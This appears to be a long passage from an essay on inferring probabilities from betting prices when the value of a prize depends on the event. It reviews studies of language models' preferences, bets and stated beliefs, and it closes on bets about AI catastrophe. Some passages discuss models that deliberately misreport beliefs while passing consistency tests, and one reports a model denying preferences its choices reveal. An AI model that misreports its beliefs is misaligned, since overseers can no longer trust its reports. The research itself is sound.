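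An experimenter could look for the drop in price using only prompts, by telling a model what it already stands to receive in each case and asking it to price one more small ticket. If the model just multiplies probabilities by payoffs, its price will not drop and the test will be uninformative. Even a clear drop might have another cause, such as the model treating a total below some round number as a loss.

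### Prices before and after evidence

Betting odds follow Bayes' rule whatever r is, so an observer can't learn r from how far the odds move when evidence comes in. The economist Jay Lu instead uses the fact that a rational person's credence before any evidence arrives must equal the average of the credences she might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one. If she expected the evidence to leave her more confident on average, she should be more confident already.

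Distorted prices do not have this property. Suppose a woman's credence in E is 0.5, and one of two equally likely signals will soon move it to 0.8 or 0.2. These average 0.5, which is her current credence. If r is 1/4, her price is 0.2 before the signal and either 0.5 or 0.059 after it. The two later prices average 0.279, which is higher than her current price.

An observer can now try out different values of r, divide each one out of her three prices, and see whether the resulting credences balance:

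| Assumed r | Credence before | After good news for E | After bad news for E | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1/8 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

Only r = 1/4 restores the balance. (Setting the average equal to the starting credence gives an equation with a single positive solution.)

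To separate credence from r, the observer must know how often each signal comes. Another woman, with a credence of 0.2 and an r of 1, would quote the same three prices if she expected good news only 32 percent of the time, because 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.059 is 0.2. Bets on the signal would not reveal how often it comes, since both women would price a ticket on good news at 0.32. The first woman knows that the chance of good news is one half, but she discounts winnings in the cases where E follows, because money is worth less to her then.

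Small mistakes about the frequency change the observer's estimates a good deal. If he thought good news came 60 percent of the time, he would conclude that r was 1/8 and her credence was 0.67.

*Bayesian Identification* (Lu 2019) uses *stochastic choice*, which records how often an agent picks each option over many similar decisions. Hiring, loan approvals and medical advice produce such records. An observer who knows how the signals from an information source relate to the states can identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from choices made under that source alone. Otherwise, he needs choices made under two sources, one strictly more informative than the other. UCLA's *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* describes an application to discrimination, distinguishing an employer's tastes from his beliefs about applicants.

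In the two-signal case, a second source of information can replace the price taken before any evidence. If a weaker source gives the first woman credences of 0.6 and 0.4, again equally often, her prices are 0.27 and 0.14. These average 0.21, compared with 0.28 for the stronger source. Both sets of credences must average to her starting credence, and r = 1/4 is again the only value for which they do.

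UC Irvine's *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), which announces a talk by Lu, states two assumptions behind an earlier version of the theory. The agent updates by Bayes' rule, and signals change her beliefs but not her tastes. If the first assumption fails, the observer can infer the wrong credence and r. For example, someone with a credence of 0.2 and an r of 1 might know that the signals are equally common and still move to 0.5 on good news and only down to 0.059 on bad. She would be overreacting to good news, but the observer would ascribe to her an r of 1/4 and a credence of 0.5. Repeating the test with evidence of a different strength would help, because a genuine r should come out the same each time. The second assumption fails if, say, a bad medical report makes a patient want to spend her savings at once.

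Of the methods so far, this one is the easiest to try on a language model. The experimenter can ask for a price in one conversation, then ask again in fresh ones that add good or bad news. He can fix how often each kind of news comes by drawing cases from a pool. If E is that a certain student will drop out, he can pick the student at random and tell the model whether her grades are above or below the pool's median. Each message then comes half the time, and he can tell the model so. The news has to be strong, because the average price under the weaker source was only 0.008 above the price before any news, and ordinary variation in a model's answers could easily hide a gap of that size.

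Telling the model how reliable a source is would not help. If the prompt says that a forecaster is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not E is true, the model's betting odds on E should rise by a factor of four when the forecaster announces E and fall by a factor of four when it announces not-E, whatever the value of r. How often the forecaster will announce E depends on the probability of E, which is what the experimenter is trying to measure. For an event that happens only once, such as a particular election, there may be no similar cases from which to count a frequency.

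### Experts with a stake in the outcome

Economists often pay people for stating probabilities instead of offering them bets. The most popular method, the quadratic scoring rule, pays a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. If money has linear value and r is 1, the expert does best by stating her true credence. Tsakas shows that otherwise her best report has odds equal to her true odds times r, as in the odds formula. Nearly all other standard methods have the same defect, because choosing a report amounts to choosing a bet.

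Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analysed the effect of an expert's outside stakes on such methods in 1988. Tsakas finds only two papers before his own that offer mechanisms for eliciting beliefs under state-dependent utility, one by Karni and one by Jaffray and Karni, both from 1999. Karni's mechanism, and the first of two by Jaffray and Karni, assume that utility is bounded. As the payments grow, the reported probabilities approach the true ones. Suppose the observer doesn't know how much someone already owns. If her utility has a floor and a ceiling, the difference between an enormous loss and an enormous gain is worth nearly the same to her whatever her wealth. But if E changes how much she enjoys money, as with the downhearted Mr Smith, the observer must still assume that this difference is worth the same in every state. The payments would also have to be ruinous or imaginary, as Jaffray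 and Karni acknowledged. An experimenter can promise a language model an imaginary fortune, but its answer would then be hypothetical.

Jaffray and Karni's second mechanism determines what the expert stands to gain or lose from E outside the mechanism, then corrects for it. It suits an investor with a hidden portfolio, but it doesn't apply when the expert cares about E for reasons other than money. Tsakas adds that it needs a lot of data.

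### Betting on a proxy

Tsakas's own method uses ordinary bets on a second event, which he calls a *proxy*. For example, suppose a man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological illness, and nobody knows whether he will recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. At face value, this means she gives him a 90 percent chance of recovery. But she might have much less use for money if he stayed paralysed.

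Now suppose that her husband is in a clinical trial, with an even chance of getting a new drug or a placebo, and that neither of them knows which he got. The experimenter asks her two questions. If he recovers, how likely is it that he had the drug? If he stays paralysed, how likely is it that he had the drug? The experimenter pays her for the accuracy of the first answer only if her husband recovers, and for the second only if he doesn't.

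These payments let her beliefs through undistorted. Let t be her probability that he had the drug, given that he recovers. Suppose she buys at price q a ticket that pays one dollar if he had the drug, and gets her money back if he doesn't recover. With p as her credence in his recovery and a₁ as the value of a dollar to her if he recovers, her expected utility changes by

p × a₁ × [t(1 − q) − (1 − t)q] = p × a₁ × (t − q).

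This is zero when q = t, whatever a₁ is. De Finetti's original calculation works again because she wins or loses every dollar in the same state of her husband's health.

Tsakas supposes that she puts the chance that he got the drug at 0.80 if he recovers and 0.40 if he doesn't. She knows the overall chance was 0.50, which is a quarter of the way from 0.40 to 0.80, so she must give him a 25 percent chance of recovery in the trial. The chance that he gets the drug and recovers is 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, which leaves 0.05 for getting the placebo and recovering. Since he gets the placebo half the time, his chance of recovery with it is 0.05/0.50, or 10 percent. The placebo does nothing, so she also gave him a 10 percent chance before the trial came up. Her insurance decision then implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

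A plain bet on the proxy would still be distorted. She has no interest in the drug apart from her husband's health, but the two are connected, and a dollar won on "he had the drug" is more likely to reach her when he is well. With Tsakas's numbers, her price for such a ticket would be

(0.20 × 81 + 0.30 × 1) / (0.25 × 81 + 0.75 × 1) = 16.5/21 ≈ 0.79,

although she knows that the chance is one half. This is why the experimenter must make each payment depend on what happens to her husband, and must take the 50 percent from the design of the trial instead of from her bets.

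The method rests on four conditions:

- Once she knows whether he has recovered, the value of money to her doesn't depend on whether he had the drug. This would fail if the company paid for the care of patients who took the drug and stayed paralysed.
- Some result of the proxy leaves her opinion where it was before anyone mentioned the proxy. Here it is the placebo, so the placebo effect would be a problem.
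- She believes the stated chance of 50 percent.
- Her two answers differ, since a useless drug would reveal nothing about recovery. With more than two states, her answers for the different states must be linearly independent.

If the first condition holds, an observer can check the fourth from her answers, but he has to assume the other three. Tsakas compares this to using instrumental variables in statistics, where a researcher who can't defend an assumption about one variable looks for another for which a similar assumption is easier to believe. It is certainly easier to believe that a widow's or a carer's finances don't depend on which pill her husband once took than that they don't depend on his health.

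If the wife worried about the placebo effect, the experimenter could use a different proxy, such as a harmless gene linked to recovery that half of all men carry. She has always been unsure whether her husband has it, so her original opinion is the average over both possibilities. The same answers of 0.80 and 0.40 would now put her credence in his recovery at 0.25 instead of 0.10. A mistake about which result leaves her opinion unchanged can therefore more than double the estimate.

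An experimenter who can't find a proxy can make one. Tsakas suggests collecting predictions from doctors, medical students or AI tools. The experimenter puts a green ball in an urn for each prediction of recovery and a red ball for each prediction of paralysis. He then adds blanks, half green and half red, that represent no prediction. He draws a ball, announces that it is green, and says what share of the green balls represent real predictions. The proxy is whether the drawn ball represents a real prediction or is a blank. The wife only needs to think that the predictions carry some information, not that the experts are good.

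Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.2 in E and an r of 1/4, and green balls stand for predictions that E will happen. The agent thinks the experts are right 80 percent of the time, and the experimenter says that half the green balls are real. The agent should put the chance that a green ball is real at about 0.71 if E happens and 0.38 if it doesn't. The same backwards calculation as before gives a credence in E of 0.35 after a green ball of unknown origin and 0.2 after a blank. An ordinary price for E would have been 0.059.

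The experimenter must state the share of real predictions among the green balls, not in the whole urn, because someone who thinks E unlikely will suspect that any green ball is a blank. He should also not reveal the number of experts and blanks. Otherwise the bettor could work out from the share how many experts had predicted E, and a blank would no longer leave her opinion unchanged.

Tsakas suggests the same design for partisan voters, who tend to overrate their own candidate's chances. Researchers usually attribute this to wishful thinking, but some of it may arise because the value of money to these voters depends on whether their candidate wins. The method also works for facts that are already settled but unknown to the bettor, which she can no longer influence.

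The proxy method does not work for the devastated husband. A payment that he receives only if his wife dies is worthless to him, so it gives him no reason to answer carefully. When the proxy is weak, a small change in an answer can greatly change the inferred credence. Suppose a gene's overall frequency is 0.50 and the two conditional estimates are 0.52 and 0.49. The inferred credence is 1/3, but it rises to 1/2 if the second estimate falls to 0.48. The bettor also has to reason carefully about cases that may never arise, which Tsakas acknowledges is hard for people.

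An experimenter can put both questions and the stated share into a prompt, and unlike Lu's method, this one works for events that happen only once. The experimenter still has to make the draw honestly and pay the model in whichever case occurs. If the model doesn't believe it will be paid, its two answers are only reports, and Nau's complaint about unsubstantiated reports applies to them too. They might still be more informative than a credence the model states when asked directly. Training could easily have taught it to give a reassuring figure for an alarming event, but is less likely to have taught it what to say about where a green ball came from.

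## What is known about prizes and bets for language models

Every method so far assumes that the bettor wants the prize. This assumption is usually safe when an experimenter offers a person ten euros. But a language model that reads "you win 10 points" receives nothing when it wins, and the words may have no effect on it. Or it may multiply points by probabilities and bet as though r were 1, like the model that counted only units in the hypothetical lotteries. For r to differ from 1, the model needs its own preferences about the prize.

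### Preferences between imagined outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" They asked about each pair repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, to measure how often a model chose one over the other.

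They then fitted utilities to these frequencies with a Thurstonian model, an old tool from psychology. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x and y have mean utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of one half each, the model picks x about 84 percent of the time. The closer two outcomes are in utility, the more often its choice flips.

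The larger models' preferences were surprisingly consistent. Mazeika and colleagues found that, for the largest models, less than 1 percent of sampled triples were cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. They also offered lotteries with stated odds, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. As models grew, a lottery's utility came closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. When asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

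The choices of a large model aren't random, but it is less clear that they express a wish for anything. In one experiment, models chose between $1,000 now and a larger or smaller sum after a delay of up to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, the shape that economists find in people. GPT-4o has no expenses and doesn't have to wait for the money, so it may have picked up the pattern from human writing about money. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training data explains why large models have similar utilities.

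They also found that a model's choices and its descriptions of them can disagree. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but it may deny this preference when asked directly. An experimenter who wants to know r should therefore not rely on asking the model whether money would be worth less to it after some event.

Could he compute r from fitted utilities instead? Mazeika and colleagues fitted one utility to each outcome taken by itself, which shows how much a model minds an event. The value ratio depends on what a prize adds in each case, so he would need to fit utilities to four descriptions: the event with and without a donation, and its absence with and without the same donation. Then

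r = [U(E, donation) − U(E, no donation)] / [U(not-E, donation) − U(not-E, no donation)].

Suppose the utilities are −1.9 and −2.0 if E happens, and 0.4 and 0 if it doesn't. Then r is 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. The gap of 0.1 is hard to measure because the model dislikes the two outcomes about equally. An error of up to 0.05 either way would put r anywhere from 1/8 to 3/8.

The formula also assumes that the size of a difference in utility is meaningful, which a ranking of outcomes alone would not guarantee. The Thurstonian model estimates these differences from how often the choice between two outcomes flips. Results with stated lotteries give some independent support for this scale, at least in the larger models.

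They also found that the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the average of the utilities of wins by individual candidates, weighted by how likely each was. An experimenter could measure belief without a prize by working backwards from the utilities to the probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible Democratic winners, and a model gives a win by the first a utility of 3, a win by the second a utility of 1, and the news that a Democrat has won a utility of 1.5. Then, if a Democrat has won, the model must give the first candidate a 1 in 4 chance of being the winner, since 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5. This is Ramsey's formula with election results in place of prizes, so r doesn't appear in the calculation. But the method works only if the model cares which of the two wins, and it relies on the model's answers about imagined states of the world.

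### Wording, penalties and payment

Critics of such findings say that a model's preferences shift with the wording of the question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, cite studies in which models acted in contradictory ways when the same problem was framed differently. They add that people contradict themselves in the same ways. Mazeika and colleagues guarded against the effect of option order by reversing it, so that a model that always answered "A" would be scored as indifferent, as it should be. Reversing the order doesn't protect against other changes, such as asking which outcome the model would bring about instead of which it would prefer.

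A penalty stated in a prompt may also fail to change a model's behavior. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes models that were told to avoid penalties for mistakes and could decline to answer, but kept answering even when the penalties were high. Their stated confidence was informative, and a simple rule of abstaining when it was low would have avoided large losses. If a model's bets don't respond to the stakes, an observer can't use them to solve for p or r, because the odds formula assumes that the bettor weighs gains against losses.

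*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) reports a pilot in which the size of a model's bet signaled its confidence, even though the stakes were fictional. Other software can use a number more easily than a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure". Betting is therefore another way to ask a model for a probability, though a rather crude one in this pilot because it used even odds. The paper recommends replacing even odds with scoring rules.

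None of these experiments gave a model anything of value or donated money on its behalf, so their evidence about how models bet concerns only hypothetical prizes. Mazeika and colleagues offered choices involving imaginary dollars, and Smolin and Wilder offered points. Yamin, Tang and colleagues avoided prizes altogether. They argue that assuming any particular utility for a language model is hard to justify, and that an incentive is hard to make credible to one in a simulation.

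### Whether bets follow stated probabilities

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models for probabilities and then had them bet on the same questions. The newest models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. The 366 questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and all had opened after the models' training data ended. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least 100 billion dollars in 2027.

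In the betting prompt, the model saw the market's probability and had 100 dollars to bet on Yes or No. Its instructions were to act as an expert trader, form its own estimate and maximize a given utility function, either linear or logarithmic. With logarithmic utility, the best stake on Yes is the Kelly criterion's fraction of the trader's money, (p − m)/(1 − m), where p is the trader's probability of Yes and m is the market's. For p = 0.554 and m = 0.454, the stake is about 18.30 dollars.

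The models could do the arithmetic. In a warm-up with a fair coin and a mispriced market, six of the seven always bet on the right side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models staked exactly the right amount. But on the Metaculus questions, no model bet on the side implied by its own stated probability more than 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the opposite side. When the utility was logarithmic, most models' stakes were further from the ideal than a stake of zero would have been.

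State-dependent utility could produce such contradictions. A trader buys Yes when her betting odds exceed the market's, so she bets on the wrong side if r is far enough from 1. Suppose she thinks Yes has a probability of 0.554 and the market price is 0.454, as above, but a dollar is worth half as much to her if the answer is Yes. Her betting odds fall from 1.24 to 0.62, equivalent to a price of 0.38, so she now bets about 15.60 dollars on No.

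But r is a poor explanation for most of the contradictions. At that market price, a model would need an r below about 0.55 to bet against a credence of 0.6, and below 0.09 to bet against a credence of 0.9. With an r below 0.09, a dollar would lose more than nine tenths of its value if an AI company reached a revenue target. Pal and colleagues found that models often bet against probabilities they had stated with high confidence. The prompt also told models that their utility depended only on money. A model that followed this instruction would have an r of 1, so any other value would have to come from preferences that the instruction failed to override.

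The way they measured belief explains some of the gap. In one method, the model answers "T" if it thinks the event will happen and "F" if it doesn't, and the experimenters read off the probability the model puts on each letter. A model that gives an event a 30 percent chance should answer "F", perhaps with near certainty, and the experimenters would then record a belief near zero. If the market probability is 20 percent, a bet on Yes fits the model's credence of 30 percent but seems to contradict the recorded belief. In their calibration tests, probabilities read from the letters were about three times as far off as those that models stated in words. However, the 79 percent ceiling applies to the stated probabilities too.

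Another possible explanation is the market price, which the models saw only when they bet. A model might reasonably move its estimate towards the price, but moving part of the way would shrink its bet without reversing it, because the estimate would stay on the same side of the price. The worked example may matter more. In the betting prompt that Pal and colleagues print for the revenue question, the only example is a bet on Yes. If that example nudged models towards Yes regardless of their estimates, they would appear to have a value ratio above 1 on every question.

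For each model, the directions of the bets under linear and logarithmic utility had a correlation of around 90 percent, so the models weren't choosing sides at random. They may have formed one estimate when asked for a probability and a different, equally stable one when asked to trade. A second experiment, which had no prize whose value could change, supports the idea that the problem isn't limited to betting. Pal and colleagues gave models trivia questions and a search tool that always returned correct answers, and told them to use it only when unsure. Some models used the tool about as often when confident as when unsure.

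### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder used newer models and found much closer agreement between bets and reports. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, E was that a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, the model read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and E was that a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, the model read about a social science experiment, and E was that one condition produced a higher average than the other.

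For every case, each model answered 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely E was, one as a number, one on a verbal scale and one as a choice between ranges. Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve expressed four thresholds in three equivalent ways. At the 20 percent threshold, for example, one prompt had an instruction to screen if the probability was at least 20 percent, one described missing a sick patient as four times as bad as screening a healthy one, and one offered a bet that gained 4 points if the patient was sick and lost 1 point otherwise.

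The question was whether a single number could account for all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case had a hidden degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, and that the chance of a yes to question j followed

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z),

where logit means log odds and βⱼ is positive. A higher z always makes a yes more likely. They put z on the scale of probabilities by requiring that the numbers a model states average out to z. Then they hid some of the answers, inferred z from the rest and predicted the hidden ones.

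Smolin and Wilder scored the predictions by how often they put two cases in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5. For the most capable models, the scores were between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 percent of the variance in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. The stated probability alone did nearly as well as all the other answers together, and for the best models it gave over 90 percent of the full set's improvement over guessing. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask a model for its credence, although it shows only that the stated number is consistent with the model's decisions.

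The agreement also has limits within a single model. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If an experimenter takes a report from one conversation and a bet from another, some of the gap between them may come from different reasoning. The experimenter can reduce this by averaging over many conversations or by asking for both after the same reasoning.

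### What a value ratio would do to these results

Suppose a model has credence p in E, the prize has a value ratio of 1/2, and the model is offered a bet that gains 4 points if E is true and loses 1 if E is false. It should accept if p × ½ × 4 is more than 1 − p, so its credence must be above 1/3, instead of the 1/5 required when the ratio is 1. In the equation that Smolin and Wilder fitted, the model is equally likely to accept or decline when logit(z) equals −αⱼ/βⱼ. Since αⱼ is free for each question, the fit puts this threshold at 1/3. The prediction scores stay as high as before, because the model still accepts the bet when its credence is highest.

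They also fitted a stricter version in which all the bets, cost instructions and threshold instructions shared the same two parameters:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where τ is the threshold that the prompt implies. For the most capable models, this version predicted answers in a domain it had not seen nearly as well. Even here, a value ratio that applied to every question would disappear into α, which would equal β × log r. A value ratio that differed between domains would do some damage to the predictions. One that varied from case to case within a domain, say with how sympathetic a patient seemed, might have shown up when Smolin and Wilder added a second hidden number to the model. It made no detectable difference. So they have some evidence against a value ratio that jumps around, but none from prediction alone against a constant one.

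A constant r should show up in the fitted thresholds. Smolin and Wilder compared these with the thresholds in the prompts for three of their models, and GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to following the instructions. The weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent instruction. Smolin and Wilder call this a framing effect and say risk aversion could explain it. An r below 1 could also explain it.

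All the bets paid out if E happened, so reversing them to pay out if E did not happen would help to tell these apart. The table shows when a bettor would accept a bet at 4 points to 1 on E, and when they would accept the same bet on not-E.

| Bettor | Accepts the bet on E if | Accepts the bet on not-E if |
|---|---|---|
| Values points equally, no reluctance | E is at least 20% likely | not-E is at least 20% likely |
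| Values points half as much if E happens | E is at least 33% likely | not-E is at least 11% likely |
| Wants twice the fair odds for any bet | E is at least 33% likely | not-E is at least 33% likely |

Bets on E alone can't distinguish the last two bettors, but adding bets against E can. A value ratio makes a bettor more willing to bet on one side, while a dislike of betting makes her less willing to bet on either. The weaker models' reluctance more likely comes from a dislike of betting, since it would be odd for a model to value points less when a stranger has kidney disease.

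We would also expect GPT-5.6 Terra's good behaviour from a model that treats the points as arithmetic. The behaviour is evidence that the model can follow stated payoffs, but it is little evidence of how the model would bet for something it wanted.

### A test that lets a distorted belief through

Yamin, Tang and colleagues designed tests that did not require knowing the utility. They asked GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. The conditions were structural heart disease, diabetes and causes of fever and of crying in children. They used 200 patients for each condition, with five repetitions.

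Suppose a model states the probability that a patient is ill and then decides whether to diagnose the illness. If the model acts on its stated belief, that belief should meet two conditions. First, it should be sufficient, meaning that an observer who knows the stated belief learns nothing more from the decision about whether the patient is ill. If the model regularly gives 30 percent for two patients but diagnoses only the one who turns out to be ill, it has information that its stated belief left out. Second, the belief should be action-guiding, meaning that the model becomes more likely to diagnose illness as its stated probability rises.

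All 16 combinations of model and medical condition failed the sufficiency test. Yamin, Tang and colleagues measured the size of the failure by predicting illness from the stated belief alone, then from the belief and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by about 5 percent on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15 percent for Llama. The reduction was largest for heart disease, at 16 percent. The second requirement, that choices move with stated belief, was clearly met in nine combinations, and the results were consistent with it in six more. It clearly failed only for Llama on fever.

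A model whose reports were distorted by a constant value ratio r would pass both tests. Such a model acts on a credence p but reports its odds multiplied by r, as if it were quoting a betting price. Each p corresponds to exactly one report, so an observer who knows the report knows as much as one who knows p, and learns nothing more from the decision. A higher p always gives a higher report, so the choices still move in the right direction.

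Suppose the model considers a missed illness and a false alarm equally bad, so it diagnoses the illness whenever its credence is at least 0.5. It divides its odds by four before reporting a probability, so a credence of 0.4 becomes a report of 0.14 and a credence of 0.6 becomes 0.27. It therefore diagnoses whenever its report is at least 0.2. An honest model that considered a missed illness four times as bad as a false alarm would also diagnose at reports of 0.2 or more. An observer with a record of such reports, decisions and outcomes cannot distinguish the two models' utilities without assuming that the reports are accurate and checking them against how often patients are ill.

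Such a check wouldn't show whether the model is honest either, because an honest model can be badly calibrated. Even a model that reported 1 − p when its actual probability was p would pass the tests, as long as the observer accepted a utility function that made it better to diagnose healthy people. An observer would reject that explanation only because he knows that diagnosis is meant to identify sick people.

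Yamin, Tang and colleagues prove that such data can test only their two conditions if the utility is unrestricted. A model that meets both conditions is indistinguishable from some near-rational agent with the stated belief, but the researchers acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated model could meet them while deliberately misreporting its belief.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues let utility depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on other facts about the patient. Suppose a model diagnoses older patients more readily because it treats a missed illness as worse for them, and its stated probabilities don't take full account of age. Its decisions would then predict illness better than its reports, and the test would count its concern for older patients as hidden belief. The researchers choose this interpretation deliberately, because choices cannot distinguish such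 a concern from a belief. Rounding could also cause failures, since a model may report the same probability for two patients when it believes one is more likely to be ill.

In the same study, the researchers asked for the probability again, this time telling the model that it would be scored by squared error. Tsakas showed that under this rule an expert with a value ratio other than 1 should shade her report. GPT-5's and DeepSeek R1's answers changed no more than they did when the researchers repeated the original question, while Llama's changed substantially more. The stronger models' steady answers are consistent with a value ratio of 1, but a model that doesn't care about its score would also give steady answers.

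### Coherent prices from a distorted belief

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for probabilities about stock returns, such as the chance that tomorrow's return falls within a certain range, with one question per conversation. To check these probabilities, they treated each one as a price and calculated the largest profit that a bookmaker could guarantee himself by trading at those prices. The models didn't bet or receive anything.

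In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return in one range, 0.3833 to a return in the next range and 0.8167 to a return in either, though the first two add up to 0.7833. If these are the prices of tickets that pay 1 when the return falls in the stated range, a bookmaker can buy the first two, sell the third and make 0.0334 whatever happens, or about 0.011 for each unit staked across the three tickets. The average profit per unit staked was 0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the main one studied, and 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the average profit tenfold.

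Checking whether a model's prices for E and not-E sum to 1 cannot detect a real value ratio, because a value ratio keeps prices coherent, as it did for the uninsured woman. But the check can rule out something that looks like a value ratio. Suppose a model doubles the odds on whatever the question asks about. If its credence in E is 0.5, it gives 0.67 when asked about E and also when asked about not-E. A bookmaker who sees both answers can sell it both tickets for a total of 1.33 and pay out 1. An experimenter who asked only about E might have concluded that the value ratio r was 2.

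If irrelevant text changes a model's stated probabilities, a prompt about a donation and a prompt about points may give different prices for reasons unrelated to the prize. Anyone measuring r by comparing two such prompts would need several wordings of each to know how large a difference to take seriously.

### Training models to act on what they say

Developers can also train a model so that its decisions match its stated beliefs. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues did this with their six small models after finding that between a quarter and a half of the decisions contradicted the belief the model gave in the same answer. They presented each decision in eight forms, including insurance, a bet that offsets a loss, and a contract to trade.

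The training worked best on familiar forms. Three of the larger models, when trained to reason step by step, went wrong on fewer than 2 percent of decisions in forms they had seen. Models trained to answer directly still went wrong on 16 to 43 percent when tested on a class of forms absent from training, such as betting and trading together. A model that handles a decision well in other words may therefore not handle it well as a bet.

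Before training, mentioning payoffs also moved the stated probability by about 0.16 to 0.24 more than noise would explain when models answered directly. Such a shift can be mistaken for a value ratio r. Suppose a model's probability is 0.2 when it is asked about the evidence alone, but rises to 0.4 when it considers a bet, so it prices the ticket at 0.4. Its odds have risen from 0.25 to 0.67, and an observer who compares the price with the first report would infer an r of about 2.7. Asking for the probability again inside the betting prompt would reveal the mistake. Training models to answer directly cut the excess shift to between 0.02 and 0.12.

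Coherence training can make a misreported belief harder to detect. It teaches a model to act on the probability it stated before training, even if the model had been acting on a different one. Suppose a model acts on a credence of 0.2 but says 0.06. It is then trained to keep saying 0.06 and to act accordingly. Its bets and reports will agree, which removes the gap that might have led an observer to suspect the report. Nothing suggests that the six models' reports were distorted like this, since the questions were on subjects such as student dropouts. The problem would matter more for subjects on which earlier training had taught a model to give reassuring answers.

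### Three explanations of the same gap

Suppose a model says that E has a probability of 0.5 but prices a small ticket on it at 0.2. Its report may be honest, and the prize may be worth a quarter as much to it if E happens as if E doesn't. It may dislike betting, or react to something else in the wording of the bet. Or its credence may really be 0.2, and its report wrong. The studies above mostly measure how large such gaps are, and two changes to the bet would help to explain them.

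| Explanation | Offer a ticket on not-E | Pay in something whose value E affects differently |
|---|---|---|
| The value of the prize depends on E | Price of 0.8, above the report | Gap changes |
| The model is reluctant to bet | Price again below the report | Gap stays |
| The report is distorted | Price of 0.8, above the report | Gap stays |

A ticket on not-E identifies reluctance, and changing the prize then separates the other two explanations. Changing the prize is harder to arrange, because the model must treat both prizes as worth having and there must be some reason to think that E affects their values differently. Swapping one kind of points for another doesn't meet these conditions.

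None of these studies varied how much a model cares about the event while keeping the evidence for it the same. Smolin and Wilder, Yamin and colleagues, and Andrews and Sarkar asked about patients, games, students, experiments and share prices, in which a model has no obvious stake. Pal and colleagues included at least one question about AI companies but did not analyse such questions separately. Mazeika and colleagues measured how much models care about hundreds of outcomes, including some about AI systems, but did not offer bets on them.

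The two kinds of experiment would be easy to combine. An experimenter could choose pairs of events that a model considers equally likely, one it cares about a great deal and one it hardly cares about, and offer the same tickets on both. If the prices matched, the experimenter could rule out a large effect of caring on bets of that kind. If they differed, the experimenter would still have to find out which of the three explanations was right.

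## Bets on an AI catastrophe

People who warn that AI could kill everyone are often told to bet on it. Some of them put the chance at 90 percent, while their critics find the idea absurd, and it matters who is right. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets out to calculate how much existential risk would be acceptable in exchange for faster economic growth. Comparing that limit with the actual risk requires a probability. Bets are an unusually poor way to get one, because few events would change the value of money more.

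### Tickets on extinction

Suppose a ticket pays 100 dollars if AI has wiped out humanity by 2030. A woman with a credence of 0.9 that this will happen would pay nothing for the ticket, since she would not be alive to collect. Her r is 0, so the odds formula multiplies her odds of 9 to 1 by zero. She would also sell such tickets for a cent each, and so would someone who thinks AI is harmless, because neither would ever have to pay out. The market price would be near zero whatever the traders believed.

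Extinction is therefore a conatively null event for almost anyone who bets for money, as the wife's death was for the devastated husband. Neither hypothetical lotteries nor Tsakas's proxy method can recover a person's credence in such an event.

A little warning before the catastrophe would only slightly raise what the woman would pay for the bet. If she expected a few weeks in which to spend her winnings, her r might be 0.01. Her betting odds would then be 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, so she would pay about 8 cents for a bet that returns a dollar. Someone with a credence of 0.08 would pay the same if money were equally useful to them either way.

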